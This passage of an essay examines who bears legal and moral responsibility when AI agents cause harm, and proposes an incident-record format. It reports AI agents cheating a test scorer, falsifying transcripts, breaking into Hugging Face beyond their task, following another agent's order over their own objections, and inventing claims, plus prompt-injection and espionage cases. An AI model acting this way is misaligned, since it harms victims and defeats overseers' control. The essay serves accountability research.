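If the burden of proof is reversed, a court can convict a company that did nothing wrong. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a company's precautions were reasonable. In an ordinary criminal trial, the court would have to acquit because prosecutors must prove carelessness, but under Slabe's offence it would have to convict because the company hasn't shown that its precautions were probably reasonable. About four in ten companies convicted on such evidence would be innocent.

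Slabe answers that the company has the evidence, and that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about. But he rejects strict criminal liability partly because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. The same argument applies to his own offence, though with less force. The rule in *Park* suggests a compromise that would still bring the records into court: the company must produce evidence of its precautions, and prosecutors must then prove that they were inadequate.

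Companies also can't easily tell in advance which precautions a court will find reasonable. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. If industry practice sets the standard, all three might escape conviction because they made similar mistakes. If the court sets a higher standard after the event, a company could be convicted for failing to do what no competitor did.

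The opposite worry is that a company could escape liability by paying for an impressive compliance programme that changes nothing. Bant and Faugno describe a "veritable cottage industry" of consultants who assess and repair corporate cultures. When Crown, an Australian casino operator, hired Deloitte to review its culture, Deloitte relied on a staff survey, interviews, focus groups and documents. A public inquiry also brought in its own expert. For deciding liability, Bant and Faugno find it more promising to examine the actual practices of the parts of a business where the misconduct occurred.

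Bant's theory deals with compliance that exists only on paper better than a bare defence of reasonable procedures does, because it judges a system by how it runs in practice. Suppose the vendor answers the jam maker's complaint by having an employee approve every message. If that employee approves 600 messages an hour, one every six seconds, nobody is really reading them. A court could ask how many messages the employee has ever stopped. By this measure, OpenAI's monitoring did not exist only on paper, since staff investigated the June 27 alert. A defence based on OpenAI's procedures would depend largely on whether the staff's advice to let the run continue was reasonable.

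## What if many contributed and no one is clearly to blame?

A court can decide what a company owes the jam maker without deciding who wronged the jam maker. The jam maker may still want to know, but the laboratory, the vendor, the retailer and the manager may each have contributed a little without doing anything very bad. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when a group is responsible for a harm but nobody can fairly hold any single member responsible for it.

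### From government offices to software

The name "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about government. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. People usually responded by blaming whoever was at the top, or everyone together. Thompson (1980) rejected both approaches. He argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise, which requires examining their excuses closely.

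The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum took the problem to computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, which she later revisited for machine learning with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- Many hands: teams build software inside companies, from parts that other people wrote, and it runs alongside other programs on somebody else's hardware.
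- "Bugs": developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, so nobody is at fault for them.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans.
- Ownership without liability: companies own the software and profit from it, but disclaim responsibility in their terms of service.

The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996. If a skin-cancer detector is supposed to be right 94% of the time, its makers can describe any particular mistake as expected. A vendor could describe the message to the jam maker as an expected mistake too. But Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as unavoidable depends on the available tools. Vendors can now test whether a negotiating agent makes things up, so a vendor that never ran such a test has a poor excuse.

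Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The comparison is weaker for an AI agent, which may choose its own target. Her conclusion that the computer is not to blame could still hold, because something can make choices without being a proper object of blame.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson. They say it occurs when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can, as quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Under Thompson's definition, the problem can be partly a lack of information. For example, outsiders don't know who approved OpenAI's restart on July 7, but they could find out from a better record. Under the stricter definition, the problem would remain if everyone's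 part were known and no one's looked very blameworthy.

The definition also requires a collective, and OpenAI is clearly one. The laboratory, the vendor and the retailer have contracts with one another but no common aim, so they are at best what van de Poel and colleagues call an occasional collection, meaning parties that could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. Expecting the three companies to have agreed on who would check the agent's claims is debatable but not absurd.

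### How each party can fall short

Blame usually requires causal contribution, control, knowledge and wrongdoing. With a few added facts, each party in the retailer case can dispute a different one of these conditions.

| Party | Condition in dispute | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's head of purchasing, who signed the contract for the software | Causal contribution | The board had already chosen it, so somebody else would have signed |
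| The laboratory | Control | It can't see or stop the messages that its customers' products send |
| The manager | Knowledge | She had never heard of the agent making a false claim |
| The vendor | Wrongdoing | It checked 10,000 test messages, found no invented safety findings and followed industry practice |

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives reasons to reject many such excuses. If the head of purchasing is excused because somebody else would have signed, then so is that other person, and so on until nobody is responsible. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. They still have to answer for the option they picked. The laboratory couldn't stop the message, but it could have refused to supply products that negotiate without any human check.

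Ignorance is a better excuse, though Thompson limits it too. To be responsible, an executive needn't have foreseen a subordinate's particular act, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because people had strong incentives to finish quickly. A manager who gives a human buyer five days to save 15% should expect some corner-cutting. It is less clear that she should expect it from software, at least if nobody has warned her.

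The vendor's excuse is the hardest to answer. If its tests were good, letting the messages go out unread might have been reasonable.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to find anyone responsible for the jam maker's losses as a whole, but easy to find who decided that nobody would read the messages. He concedes that the individual faults can still add up to much less than the harm. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can't make up the difference, because it measures causal contribution, not fault. The known failures at OpenAI include a poor judgement by on-call staff and a hurried reply to a worried email, neither of which seems to be on the scale of an attack by hundreds of AI agents.

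### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a further problem. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) retells one of his examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its makers have taken great care that it won't miss a cancer but less care to avoid false alarms, which can cost healthy people money and cause them considerable distress. In a passage quoted in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines can't, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. Society must then either give the machines up, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge.

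List is doubtful that unpredictability alone excuses anybody. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some supposed gaps are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In others, somebody is indirectly to blame. A person who does harm while drunk may have had no control at the time, but could have stayed sober. Likewise, the vendor couldn't control what the second agent wrote that week, but months earlier it could have required a human to approve threats.

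This rules out many supposed gaps, but probably not all, because the earlier mistake may be small even when the harm is large. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mainly define a gap as a case where no human can be blamed, which makes gaps easier to deny. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can assign and how much seems called for, so a gap can remain even after several people have accepted some blame.

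Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people instead of too few. He is writing about answerability, the duty to explain oneself, rather than blame. He argues that people have this duty if they caused a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The parents may ask the driver what happened, and it would be callous of him to reply that the death had nothing to do with him. After a crash involving a driverless lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers could all owe the family an explanation. The jam maker could demand one from the laboratory, the vendor and the retailer without first proving that any of them was at fault, though each might well blame the other two.

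Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four in 2021. In Da Silva's summary they are:

- a culpability gap, where no responsible agent can be found to blame;
- a moral accountability gap, where people become less able to reflect on their own behaviour and explain that of others;
- a public accountability gap, where people can't obtain the reasons for a decision;
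- an active responsibility gap, where people don't understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does.

METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in narrowed the public accountability gap, because outsiders could learn why the AI agents had attacked. It did not narrow the culpability gap, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident. The on-call staff's advice to let the test continue after they found the message board may be an example of an active responsibility gap. Da Silva objects to treating these gaps as parts of one problem, because they have different causes and closing one can leave the others open. That is a good reason to investigate them separately, but not to ignore the three that don't concern blame, since victims may want to know why they were harmed as much as who was to blame.

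### Is the gap from AI a new one?

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the gap attributed to AI reduces to older problems. The full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), has the same conclusion. The argument starts from the claim that the gap arises because AI systems upset the condition of control. Which older problem it reduces to then depends on what kind of agent an AI system is:

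- If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, the gap becomes a question about collective agents that can be responsible, as some philosophers think companies can.
- If it is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, only the humans are left to answer, and the gap is a case of many hands.
- If it is neither a moral agent nor responsible, the result is the same.

We can test the claim about many hands by imagining one person who did everything the humans did and knew everything they knew. Courts mostly refuse to combine people's intentions this way, but doing so is harmless in a thought experiment. If that person would be to blame, the responsibility gap existed only because the work and knowledge were divided. If that person would be blameless too, the division can't explain the gap.

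In the Hugging Face case, this imaginary person knew of all the earlier warnings and restarted the test anyway. Most people would blame them for at least the restart, so the case looks like a problem of many hands. In the retailer case, the answer depends on the tests. If the vendor's 10,000 test messages were clean and nobody else had any warning, the imaginary person knew of no danger and isn't to blame either. The harm is then either an accident, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would conclude, or a case of the gap that Matthias described. The reduction therefore works better for the real incident than as a general rule.

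The other half of the argument is also open to doubt. If an AI agent could bear responsibility, it would seem to be one more individual to blame, and it isn't clear why the argument needs a collective. List compares AI systems with companies because both are non-human agents, but he notes that people make up a company, whereas they only design and run an AI system. A theory of collectives applies to an AI agent mainly when the agent works as a member of a collective.

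Llorca Albareda does accept that AI brings new things to be responsible for, such as huge collections of data and the criteria used in training, and that it affects far more of life than most technologies.

### Can hundreds of AI agents form one group agent?

According to List, some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group must have something like beliefs and goals, and the ability to act on them. List thinks the best evidence that a group is an agent is that social scientists can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. Companies and states qualify, but workers on strike generally don't, because cooperation alone isn't enough and the individual workers remain the agents.

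A standard example, which Da Silva retells, shows how a group can decide something that none of its members wants. Three employees vote on whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes through only if a majority says yes on each of three issues. Each employee says no on a different issue and so opposes the cut. But every issue passes by two votes to one, and the firm cuts their pay.

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a procedure that could work similarly. At least one risky step went ahead because nobody objected in time. The agents also shared notes and divided the work. But METR could explain most of what happened by following messages from one agent to another, without assuming the board as a whole wanted anything. At most, the 700 agents seem to have been a weak group agent that lasted a few days.

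The agents as a group would still not have been fit to bear responsibility. List says this requires the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them, as well as adequate knowledge and control. Individual agents recorded that the attack was outside their task, but the group had no reliable way to act on such doubts. It also had no money to pay a fine and no future conduct that a penalty could improve.

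It is more useful to consider OpenAI as a group that includes its AI agents. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that such a group can be culpable because its human members give it moral understanding. But it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans in the right roles. OpenAI's staff decided on the restart, so OpenAI could be culpable for that. They didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face and played no part in choosing it, so OpenAI might not be culpable for it.

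Under this account, a company could benefit from removing people from its decisions. Storrs-Fox recognizes this danger and wants regulators to pay attention to where humans are placed in such groups. A company could still be culpable for organizing itself badly, and in OpenAI's case that seems closer to what went wrong than the attack does.

### Blame on the nearest human

People can also find someone to blame too easily. When an automated system causes harm, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

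One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed, and they reduced the flow of cooling water. They received much of the blame, although their instruments had misled them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, partly because automation normally did this flying and they had little practice at it.

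The retail manager, the only human named in the log, could become a crumple zone, and so could the employee who approves 600 messages an hour for the vendor. AIhub adds that people in this position correct errors all day, while the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If the employee stops thirty false claims in a month and misses one, the vendor may advertise the agent as dependable and dismiss the employee.

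### Blame the group, name someone in advance, or just pay

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. An inquiry found the company's procedures terrible, and List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, alongside any individuals who were at fault. That fits OpenAI, but it fits the jam maker's case less well because the retailer, the vendor and the laboratory have no common management to hold responsible. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same difficulty about automated cars, which often come from networks of contributors without a clear hierarchy.

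Thompson objects that blaming only the group either condemns or excuses all its members alike, whatever each one did. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately naming no individuals. One of its chairs later explained that if it had, newspapers would have written about nothing else. That may be true, but officials can learn little from a report without names about what they should have done in the same job.

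Thompson would use past failures mainly to assign duties for the future. An organisation would name overseers who must watch for dangerous flaws in its structure and correct them or recommend changes. If the overseers failed, they would clearly be to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more people.

At OpenAI, one person could have had the duty to read every security alert about a test and the power to refuse a restart. That person should be independent and well informed, but these aims conflict. An insider would hear informally from colleagues about a strange message board but might also worry about delaying a launch, while an outsider could refuse more freely but might never learn that the board existed.

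Naming someone in advance weakens the link between blame and fault, and can deliberately create a crumple zone. Porter and colleagues offer criteria that reduce this risk. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other tasks. A duty to approve a message every six seconds isn't achievable, and an engineer told both to deliver on time and to guarantee safety may have conflicting tasks. Naming someone in advance also works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. In the retailer case, the three companies would have to divide the duties by contract, or a law would have to divide them.

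Strict liability requires no finding of fault. List suggests it as a backup for AI systems that can't be responsible agents, and would make the owner or operator pay. That would encourage safer systems and lead companies to buy insurance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made a fuller case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous activities, for which American law already imposes strict liability. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, he would also let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk of one, without proof of malice or recklessness.

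The punitive part matters for Hugging Face because the damage was modest compared with what such agents might do, so ordinary compensation would give OpenAI little reason to change. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and somebody would have to sue. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead. Weil's rule might not help the jam maker, since strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers physical harm, but List's broader version could make the retailer pay.

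If the jam maker is paid under a no-fault rule, it also gets no finding that anyone wronged it. A careful company and a careless one would owe the same amount for the same harm, though the careless one would probably have to pay more often. Kiener's duty to answer could partly make up for the missing finding, because a company would have to explain itself even when it was not at fault.

Both the payment and the explanation require somebody who can be asked for them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper borrows a solution from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. Nobody has to think the ship did wrong. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or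 have it shut down. Ships are valuable, though, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post may have owned nothing. If its operator had never come forward, the most Shambaugh could have hoped for was that somebody would switch it off.

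## How could an incident record show divided intent and cause?

Before an incident record can divide intent and cause among several parties, someone has to identify those parties. If the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had stayed silent, the operator's name would have been blank on even a perfect form.

### Tracing an AI agent to its operator

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is usually split. The victim sees what the agent did. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to a customer's account, but it can't tell which of its many sessions did the harm. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd activity in its own systems, and nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to ask OpenAI to step in.

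Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plant something distinctive where the agent will read it, note the time, and ask model hosts to search their logs from around then. A made-up reference number is enough if the operator isn't hiding, and in their tests the search found every such code they had put into a conversation. Any long, unique passage the agent read also works, so the text of Shambaugh's rejection might have led to the operator's account if the agent ran on a hosted model.

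An operator who is hiding can have incoming text reworded before the model sees it, so the authority has to rely on combinations of traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood together with a topic. At one setting, the search found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 conversations were under way in the time window, that error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the true one. A stricter setting would cut the false matches to about 20, but it found only 79% of marked conversations. When the operator knew every possible trait and rewrote any it found, the first setting found only 19.2% of marked conversations.

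Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a shortlist for people to review, which seems right. The method doesn't cover operators who run models on their own machines. Identifying an account also provides no evidence of what its holder wanted.

### Which logs an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

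- System factors come from development: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use: the task, the tools and the available information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, decide well or carry out a decision. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

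In the retailer case, the vendor's standing text is a system factor, the Friday deadline is a contextual factor, and inventing the glass is a failure of decision-making. Each kind of factor needs different evidence. The user's prompt is evidence only about context, and the history of changes to the system is evidence only about development, while the model's written reasoning can be evidence about all three. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact model version, the list of tools and redacted logs in the incident report. Companies would keep the full logs, the change history and details of how the agent got access to each tool, and give them to investigators on request.

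They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email a user hidden instructions that led the assistant to disclose the user's private data. The harmful aim was the outsider's, and the user had given no harmful instruction. Public notices don't show whether the assistant mistook the stranger's instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Its written reasoning might, which would help to show whether Copilot was more like the nurse who believes the syringe holds medicine or the one who knows it holds poison.

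Ezell and colleagues draw on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme for analysing aviation accidents. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Their version for AI agents has no separate category for supervision, although supervision matters a great deal at Hugging Face. The version has no obvious place for the on-call staff's advice in June or the decision to restart the test in July.

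In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to draft a list of what a report should contain when somebody attacks an AI agent. They think the part describing the agent could also be used when the agent itself does the harm. Much of the list pairs what was planned with what happened: the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised, the tools it had and the tools it used, the planned arrangement of agents and the actual one. OpenAI planned for isolated agents, but about 1,200 ended up on a shared message board. Recording those two facts would be enough to show that something had gone badly wrong, without first having to establish intent.

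The list also includes whose permissions the agent used, everything it read from or wrote to memory, all messages between agents, and the delegation chain back to the person or agent that began it. Memory matters because an attacker can plant an instruction there long before the harm. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. The rules don't specify fields for delegation or memory, and six months may be too short to notice a slow attack. The experts' list doesn't include what anyone at the company knew.

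### Design as evidence of fault

*Operational Agency* is written for courts and concentrates on the people behind an AI system. It treats the goals that developers built into the system as evidence of those people's intent, the system's ability to predict harm as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their care. A causal graph then connects people, organisations and AI agents with arrows. Each arrow has a direction, a description and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. Only the people and organisations can be held liable.

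In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. If the developer rewarded speed above legal compliance, the system's own logs warned of infringement, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, the arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is heavy, while the arrow from an innocent user is light. A single internal email about a risk might justify only a moderate weight, but repeated warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one.

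The three features are informative about OpenAI, but they need careful interpretation. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is evidence about OpenAI's care and foresight much more than its intent, because nobody has shown that anyone wanted a model that cheats. Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of written reasoning on that test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *Operational Agency* treats such machine-generated warnings as evidence of what a developer should have known. An incident record has to separate that from what anyone actually knew.

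I think the weights on the arrows are the weak point, because a single label can't show what went into each one. Each weight combines purpose, foresight and care into one judgement, so two arrows can both have high weights for quite different reasons.

### A record with a row for each party

The record below is an original synthesis of the doctrines, and no database or law uses it. Each party and each AI agent gets a row. Agents that did the same thing can share one. There are eight columns, and at least one doctrine depends on each:

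- **Goal set:** the outcome the party wanted. Criminal purpose depends on it, as does guilt for a crime committed through a blameless intermediary.
- **Instruction given:** the words, the recipient and the date. Courts need these to decide whether somebody ordered, encouraged or forbade the act.
- **Authority granted:** what the party could do in another's name, and whether it could stop the agents. Agency law needs the first, and the rule in *Park* about company officers needs the second.
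- **Knowledge and its date:** the basis for knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness, and for treating employees' knowledge as the company's.
- **Action taken:** the actus reus, including a failure to act where there was a duty.
- **Apparent aim:** functional intent, and whether an employee in the same position would have been on a frolic.
- **Causal role:** the but-for and NESS tests, and whether a later informed choice broke the chain.
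- **Strength of evidence:** civil and criminal courts require different standards of proof.

Evidence is "strong" if someone outside the company has examined the underlying records, "medium" if it is a detailed company account or a document that a journalist has seen, and "weak" if it is a bare statement. Even strong evidence can mislead, because the agents at Hugging Face falsified parts of some transcripts.

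### The Hugging Face record

The first four columns cover what each party wanted, said, was allowed to do and knew.

| Party or AI agent | Goal set | Instruction given | Authority granted | Knowledge and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Release models on time | Tests must move quickly | Over the company's testing | Months before: two employees' worries about monitoring |
| Team that saw a message board | Not known | Not known | Not known | Late May: the board and forbidden internet access |
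| On-call staff | Deal with alerts | Advised that the run could continue | To advise; power to stop the run not known | June 27: agents were using a message board |
| Leaders of the response | Repair the service | Not known | Over the response | July 5: signs of an intruder; by OpenAI's account, not the board's significance |
| Staff who restarted the test | Measure ability to attack software | Use only the intended flaw | To test models, not to enter other companies | Not known |
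| Coordinating agent | Make cheated results look honest | Hundreds of assignments | None over other agents | July 9: the board's flags came from cheating |
| Agent that led the break-in | Deeper access to Hugging Face | Told others to hold while it prepared | None | Not known |
| Agent that paused | Not known | None known | None | Before acting: Hugging Face was outside its task |
| Agents that declined | Stay out of the attack | Some objected on the board | None | On reading the board: the attack was unethical |

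The other four cover what each did and how well anyone can prove it.

| Party or AI agent | Action taken | Apparent aim | Causal role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Kept up the pace of testing | Release on time | Not known | Medium |
| Team that saw a message board | No wider warning known | Not known | Possible, by omission | Weak |
| On-call staff | Traced the alert, advised against stopping | Not known | Possible, through the advice | Medium |
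| Leaders of the response | Rebuilt the service, tightened access | Make the service safe to use | Possible: the repair wasn't enough | Medium |
| Staff who restarted the test | Launched tens of thousands of agents | A measurement | But-for cause | Strong for the launch; approver not known |
| Coordinating agent | Organised work on fooling the scorer, sent some break-in assignments | Pass a check it expected | One contributor among many | Strong |
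| Agent that led the break-in | Took control of servers, directed others | Learn how the scorer worked, or find solutions | Part of a sufficient set | Strong for the acts, disputed for the aim |
| Agent that paused | Went ahead after another agent's "GO" | Follow the order | Part of a sufficient set | Medium |
| Agents that declined | Left, or obstructed the copying of data | Avoid harm outside the task | None | Medium |

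If an incident record had only one field for intent, "unintentional" would be accurate for the staff, as far as anyone knows, but it would hide an agent that wrote down why it shouldn't attack, waited, and then attacked on another agent's order. "Intentional" would hide the agents that refused. OpenAI has published messages from several of these agents, and it reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A developer trying to prevent the next attack would want to know why agents on the same message board made opposite choices.

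The most useful cell may be the empty one for what the restart's approver knew about the message board. A single field marking intent as present or absent would not prompt anyone to find out.

A separate column for evidence also helps prevent double counting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the June 27 alert and the advice that followed, but its source was OpenAI's own report. The entry for the on-call staff would stay at "medium" no matter how many newspapers repeated that report.

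### The espionage record

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 needs only three rows.

| Party or AI agent | Goal set | Instruction given | Authority granted | Knowledge and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Break into about thirty chosen organisations | Presented the work as defensive testing | None from the targets | From the start: it was an attack |
| Claude | None of its own known | Not known | From the operators only, for supposed tests | A false story |
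| Anthropic | Offer a general-purpose model | None for the campaign | Gave customers access to the model | After the campaign had begun |

| Party or AI agent | Action taken | Apparent aim | Causal role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Chose targets, made the key decisions | Espionage | Free and informed cause | Medium |
| Claude | Did 80 to 90% of the work | Finish the tests it had been told about | Cause, without an informed choice | Medium |
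| Anthropic | Released the model, later disclosed the campaign | Ordinary use by customers | Earlier cause; the operators' choice probably breaks the chain | Strong for the release |

"Intentional" is the right value for the operators, but it doesn't show that the agent doing most of the work had been lied to, or when Anthropic first had reason to suspect the campaign. That timing matters if anyone claims the company should have stopped it sooner.

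The operators' row contains the harmful goal, the knowledge and the informed choice. In the Hugging Face incident, no human row contains a harmful goal. A researcher could search a database for that pattern to find other incidents in which AI agents did deliberate damage that no person is known to have wanted. A search for "AI, intentional" would also return deepfake scams.

### Blame, paperwork and disagreement

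Safety investigators often argue that people report mistakes only if they don't expect punishment, and a table that records what each person knew looks like a list of suspects. Aviation rules suggest that people can be required to report mistakes and still be protected when they do. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting and requires identities to be removed. It also follows a principle called "just culture", under which employers and authorities don't punish honest mistakes that fit a person's training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Somebody still has to judge the person's state of mind to tell these apart.

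The shared copy of the record could therefore name roles, as the tables above do, while an independent body keeps the names. This would protect people better in routine cases than in famous ones. Only a handful of employees can have been on call at OpenAI on June 27, and their colleagues know who they were. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover many reports, because a rare combination of entries can identify a company or a person. An attack by 700 agents is a rare combination even with broad categories. Removing names won't hide the staff in such cases, so they would need legal protection from reprisals for what they report.

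Companies also have reasons to file as little as possible. Pustozerova and colleagues note that fear of exposing trade secrets has led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, and they warn that too much paperwork can itself cause failures. They leave open which fields should be compulsory. A workable first notice might state only who ran the agents, what the agents did and what instructions they had, and come with a duty to preserve the logs. Preserving the logs is more urgent than analysing them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, so a slow investigation could find them already deleted. According to its technical report, OpenAI did keep a copy of the storage when it took its compromised service offline in July.

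The full record could then come later, and most incidents wouldn't need a long one. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would take two or three rows. A case like Hugging Face takes a lot of work, and even METR's investigation produced evidence mainly for the agents' rows.

Coders will disagree about some entries. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that repeated work on the definitions, examples and procedures of the CSET taxonomy reduced disagreement between its coders but didn't remove it, partly because coders bring different personal and cultural experience. They give no figures. Even a high figure for agreement can flatter a simple field. In the 988 incidents that a language model coded with the MIT fields, 57% were unintentional, 42% intentional and 1% other. Two coders who picked values at random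 in those proportions would agree about half the time, since 0.57² + 0.42² + 0.01² ≈ 0.50. If they agreed on 80% of incidents, they would be only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa.

Dividing a record into more cells gives coders more chances to disagree. The Hugging Face record has nine rows and eight columns, or 72 cells. If two coders agreed on each cell 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would produce identical records only about one time in forty. But they would differ on fewer than four cells on average, and readers could see which ones. With a single intent field, two coders may agree about every fact and still give different answers because they have different parties in mind. A database should publish agreement rates for each column. I expect coders to agree well on dates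 and instructions but poorly on apparent aims, in which case users should trust trends in the first two more.

### Missing facts and later corrections

Early accounts are often wrong, especially about intent. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer. Its investigators had gone back to OpenAI twice for more data and substantially revised their report both times. The published report is still inconsistent about when the test runs started, giving July 7 in one place and July 8 in another.

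The "known" and "potential" labels of the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy offer a good model for handling this. According to Paeth and colleagues, coders also attach the passage each entry rests on and their reasons, and can upgrade or downgrade the entry later. In the proposed record, the apparent aim of the agent that led the break-in would have a history:

- July 29: find answers to the test. Potential, from the companies' early accounts.
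- August 26: learn how the scorer worked. Potential, from METR's reading of the transcripts. The earlier entry stays as a rival, because OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver.

Nobody would overwrite the July entry. A regulator who acted on it in early August could then show that the decision was reasonable at the time, and researchers could measure how often first reports get the motive wrong.

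Each "not known" in an incident record should include a reason, the name of whoever is most likely to have the answer, and a date for asking again. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that the person compiling a record can't get from information that nobody can recover, such as logs that no longer exist. A third kind is information that somebody holds and won't release. OpenAI presumably knows who approved the July 7 restart, for example, but whatever the May team failed to write down may be permanently lost.

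Companies could abuse the "not known" option, since it is safer than an admission. The form could make this harder by requiring filers to list whom they asked and which logs they searched. A company that answered "not known" when asked who approved its own restart would then have to state that it had asked its managers and none of them could say.
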